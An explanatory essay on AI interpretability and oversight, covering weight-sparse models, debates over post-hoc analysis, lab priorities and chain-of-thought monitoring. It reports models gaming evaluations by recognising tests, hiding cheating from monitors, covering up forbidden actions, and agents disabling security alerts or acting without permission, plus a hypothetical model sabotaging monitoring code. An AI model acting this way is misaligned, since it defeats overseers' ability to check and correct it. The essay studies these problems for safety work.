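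The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, another algorithm removed as many components as possible while keeping performance at a set level, and fixed each removed component at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely damaged performance.

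One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, and the researchers could describe every one. The GPT-2 small study, by contrast, left whole MLP layers running without explaining them.

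Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The researchers tested the full model on long lists, and it failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new kind of failure is stronger evidence for a circuit than matching the model's ordinary outputs.

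These are favourable cases. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, some components still did several unrelated jobs. Gao and colleagues also accept that replacing components with averages isn't a complete test of faithfulness. Sparsity makes reverse engineering easier, but people still have to find, label and test the circuits after training.

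A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute than an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Steerling's concept layer adds far less, partly because it leaves the transformer before it almost unchanged, while sparse training simplifies the whole network. Gao and colleagues have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

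Gao and colleagues therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple mappings, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar edit in a second task had a weaker effect. The sparse model is again a surrogate here, although researchers can test it by intervening on the original. Gao and colleagues suggest training such surrogates on narrow subjects like deception or refusal, which would need less compute.

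A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have meanings of their own, applying two complementary checks to small sparse and ordinary models, including Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary ones. This supports the idea that sparsity simplifies computation throughout a model, not only in a few chosen circuits. The finding doesn't reduce the compute that sparse models need.

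### Other designs

The April 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes several other approaches. Additive models apply a separate function to each input feature and add the results, so they are easy to read but too limited for most language tasks. B-cos language models replace ordinary layers with ones whose weights align more closely with the evidence in the input. Backpack models give each word several fixed "sense vectors" and predict from a weighted sum of them. This lets an editor change one sense of a word directly, but a fixed set of senses may not capture how words interact. Some mixture-of-experts models divide the network into many small specialised parts and choose a few for each input. A sparse or modular network can still have parts that people can't interpret. According to the survey, researchers have no agreed way to measure whether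 these designs are interpretable, and have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

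## Whether frontier safety must accept understanding gained after training

Nobody has yet built a frontier model that people can read throughout. Many safety researchers conclude that they have to study opaque models after training, whatever the faults of doing so. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI systems will be opaque neural networks.
2. Interpretable systems can't match them at a tolerable cost.
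3. Developers and governments won't pay more than that or settle for weaker systems.
4. Safety work on the most capable systems must therefore use understanding gained after training.

### Will the most capable systems be opaque?

The first premise fits the record so far, and there is some reason to expect that it will continue to. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago. They add that if a paragraph could explain a whole frontier model, a far smaller model could probably do the same work.

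This is a good reason to doubt that a frontier model as a whole has a short description, but a weaker reason to doubt that any single behaviour does. A language model stores an enormous number of facts, but its mechanism for refusing a request could still be simple.

Developers also partly choose how opaque their models are. Current reasoning models do some of their work in English. A developer that adopts a looped architecture lets the model do more of that work without writing it out.

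### How much would interpretability cost?

Guide Labs' concept layer adds little to the cost of a model but leaves most of the network opaque. Weight-sparse training simplifies the whole network but needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute, so the equivalent of a $1 billion training run would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it saw no signs that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. Steerling-8B was released later, but it does little to change that judgement because so much of it is still opaque.

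The gap between interpretable models and black boxes may not be permanent. Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on new paradigms for interpretability, observe that most research measures only how well models predict, so people who build interpretable models are always catching up. Today's gap therefore partly reflects where researchers have put their effort. Nobody knows how much of a hundredfold penalty would remain if interpretable models received as much engineering as ordinary transformers have.

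The second premise is therefore better supported as a claim about the next few years than as a permanent one. That may be enough for DeepMind's team, which gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match people at most tasks within two to five years.

### Would anyone pay for it?

The third premise is about what people will choose, and competition affects the choice. Suppose two companies could each make their models 10% better by adopting a design that hides more of the reasoning. If both refuse, neither falls behind and both can still monitor their models. If only one refuses, it loses customers to the other. Each may therefore adopt the design even though both would prefer that neither did.

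Davies and Bearman think frontier developers have a problem of this kind. Most seem to consider monitorability important, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. OpenAI faced heavy scrutiny when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, but released the model anyway.

Developers do make some sacrifices voluntarily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

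Six weeks is still a small burden compared with a hundredfold increase in compute. The third premise is plausible for very large burdens that one company would have to bear alone. A law that imposed the same burden on every domestic competitor would change the comparison, though it wouldn't bind companies abroad. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so an American government might resist any rule that seemed likely to cause a longer delay.

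### Does Rudin's rule reach general-purpose models?

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model is equally accurate. No interpretable model matches a frontier model across everything it can do, so the ban wouldn't stop anyone from building frontier models, but it would rule out some uses of them. If a short scorecard were as accurate as a chatbot at deciding who gets a loan, a bank would have to use the scorecard, even though the chatbot can do many other things.

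She and her co-authors later proposed a stricter rule that puts the burden of proof on the deployer, which would come close to banning frontier models from the decisions it covers. The argument from competitiveness leaves out the option of not using these models for such decisions. A hospital can refuse to let an opaque system prescribe drugs, even if nobody can build an interpretable system that does it as well.

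Keeping frontier models out of decisions such as those about loans or bail would not remove the need to understand them, because they can also cause trouble in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought this included notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts.

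### Having to use a method is not a reason to trust it

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that researchers have to use these methods, not that the methods are reliable. A developer with only a weak method for checking a model's intentions has to use it, but also has a reason to give the model less access to important systems than a reliable method would justify. A lack of alternatives doesn't answer Rudin's objection that people trust explanations they have no way to check.

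Leading researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly don't claim that it can provide robust guarantees about models. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that anyone will understand models well enough to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

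### The case against the mechanistic programme

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that mechanistic interpretability should receive much less money and attention. They regard a frontier model as a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. Their other argument is the approximation objection applied to safety. A model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They expect such an explanation to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

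Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the record of interpretability research, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". In 2021 researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

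That is too strong. Their list of failures includes saliency maps, which don't attempt to reverse-engineer a network, and leaves out the network that adds on a clock, which researchers did reverse-engineer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to a similar complaint with examples of interpretability work that led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. But these examples mostly concern performance, so they don't show that mechanistic work has made models safer.

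Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a "top-down" approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons. In representation engineering, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. They typically do this after training, so the method is as post-hoc as circuit analysis.

The approach makes a more modest claim. Researchers have to show that changing the direction changes the model's behaviour as they want, but they don't have to explain the steps in between. Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant pathways still applies, because changing a direction can change what a model does even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

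### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

DeepMind's team has abandoned complete reverse engineering as its main goal, for reasons that partly overlap with the critics'. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders had persistent errors. Networks often compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Frontier models also now use long chains of thought and call software tools repeatedly, which most existing techniques handle badly.

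The team's main example of what to do instead comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes one prompt as telling the model, in effect, that it was being tested, and the other that it was talking to a real user. The researchers subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method for this.

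The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but they still discovered that a reassuring result was wrong. The 8% needs more caution, because subtracting a vector might also make the model behave badly by disrupting it in some other way. DeepMind's team says that distinguishing such disruption from the intended effect is a core difficulty. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the 0%, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how the model behaves with real users.

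The team now judges its methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. In one, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to identify it. In another, researchers look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. The team tries simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and turns to complicated ones only if those fail.

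Testing explanations on proxy tasks is better than judging them by how convincing they look, because a method can fail a proxy task. But passing one doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that helps people make better decisions with highlights that mean nothing. A method can also pass for reasons that won't hold later. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

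Other researchers object to the team's priorities. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a wider debate between pragmatists and researchers who still want a full bottom-up account of networks, such as Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers. It suggests that both sides miss something. DeepMind's team calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and wants people to judge it by what it achieves on real tasks.

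### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

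Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

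Tools that translate activations into text are among the team's more promising results, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence on natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. As written reasoning becomes less informative, the company may therefore come to need these tools more before anyone has found a good way to check their output.

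### Training models so that their explanations can be checked

Madsen and colleagues (2024) think both sides of the original dispute have failed, because interpretable models tend to be uncompetitive, too specialised or less interpretable than their designers believe, and explanations of black boxes can seldom be shown to be faithful. They don't conclude that bias tests should replace explanations, because a test can only measure a bias that somebody has thought of. In one investigation, a hospital's hiring software accepted only applicants with programming experience for a job typing patients' data into a computer, a bias for which nobody would have had a standard test.

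They describe three newer approaches that change how developers train a model without requiring every part of it to be readable. In the first, developers design the model so that people can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful. For example, Steerling-8B's developers trained it on many texts with masked words, which makes masking a fairer test of whether a word mattered.

The second approach trains the model so that explanations of it become more faithful, and the third trains it to produce an explanation along with its answer. Both risk rewarding the wrong thing. A model that learns to score well on one test of faithfulness may not do well on others, and a model that learns to explain itself may learn to say what people find convincing. The first approach carries less of this risk because it aims to make errors easier to find. Madsen and colleagues warn against assuming that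 explanations are faithful under any of the three approaches.

These approaches weaken the argument from competitiveness, because its second premise compares opaque models only with interpretable ones. A developer could keep an opaque network and still make choices before or during training that let people learn more about it afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the internal reasoning of a frontier model.

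### Keeping the reasoning readable

Written reasoning is the most important case of this kind, since developers can decide whether to preserve it. They could keep models dependent on text for difficult work, though a model that could bypass text might be faster or more capable, because text is a narrow channel. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses how major algorithmic advances affect monitorability before it uses them in training. The assessment doesn't commit the company to rejecting an advance that makes models harder to monitor, but it does mean the company considers that loss before the model exists.

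Developers can also choose not to train against the monitor. OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed that if a model is penalised when the monitor finds it planning to cheat, it may then cheat without writing about it. Developers who don't penalise these plans have to tolerate some alarming text and correct the behaviour another way. They also give up little performance, much less than they would by redesigning the network. The policy is incomplete, because training on final answers can affect the reasoning too.

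Davies and Bearman want developers to publish enough for outsiders to see whether monitorability is declining. They started with 21 possible measures and chose five:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easy the text is to follow, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- how the model scores on several kinds of faithfulness test;
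- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone.

Their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some of this information but none publishes all of it. At least one developer has published each item, so publishing the full list seems feasible. But the companies use different tests, which makes their results hard to compare, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests without access to the models' reasoning. Developers have some good reasons to restrict that access. Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose limiting access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified parties.

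Disclosure could also help the two competing companies, because each could see whether the other was keeping their agreement. But the release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that embarrassment may not be a strong enough incentive. Legal duties would be stronger. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train new frontier models or use them internally. Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Under such a law, a design that hid a model's reasoning might delay a company by months, which could give it a commercial reason to choose the readable design.

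### Leads, alarms and certificates

How reliable a method has to be depends on what people use it for. An investigator looking for ideas can tolerate far more errors than a regulator deciding whether a model is safe:

| Use | What the method has to do | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | Make some suggestions that turn out to be right | Test each suggestion by experiment |
| Triggering review | Catch most violations without too many false alarms | Measure both error rates on known cases |
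| Certifying safety | Rule out every serious fault | No adequate check exists |

A method that is mostly wrong can still be useful for finding leads. If one suggestion in ten is right and each takes an hour to test, an investigator will find a good one in about ten hours on average. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about drug discovery, where an explanation of a model suggests a hypothesis and scientists then test it on real molecules. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, although simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

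Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be confused, or it might be trying to disable the monitor, and a company needs rigorous evidence of which before it can respond properly. An autoencoder's description of the model's activations might suggest which explanation to investigate first, but investigators would still need to test it. They could vary the instructions or the purpose of the code and see when the flaw appears.

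A monitor needs known error rates to trigger review, but it doesn't need to fully explain the model's behavior. AISI notes that a monitor can set off automatic safeguards as well as human review, so an alarm may lead to a pause before anyone has worked out what the model was doing. The monitor also has to be running. Davies and Bearman describe an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

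Developers can also combine monitors. Suppose one monitor reads a model's text, another reads its activations, and each misses 20% of violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both miss the same violations, they will still miss 20%. The activation monitor is therefore most useful if it catches violations that the text doesn't reveal, even if it is no more accurate overall.

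Certification is much harder because it is a claim about what a model will not do. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate of about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 1 in 1,000. The model could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

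OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about what a test is looking for can distort the results in an unexpected direction. Models that often reasoned this way respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use.

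OpenAI plans to rely more on adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with a lot of compute keep changing a model's tasks and surroundings to try to make it misbehave. It wants this to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A determined search that finds no misbehavior is better evidence than routine tests that find none. But the strength of that evidence depends on how good the auditors are, and OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

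In principle, mechanistic interpretability could show that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving people, which tests can't do. That would require a complete account of the network, a goal that DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from. A regulator with the powers Amodei proposes would therefore have to rely on incomplete evidence, and its decisions would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. Such evidence would favour release if the regulator had to show that a model was dangerous, but delay if the developer had to show that it was safe, as Rudin's stricter rule requires deployers to justify a black box.
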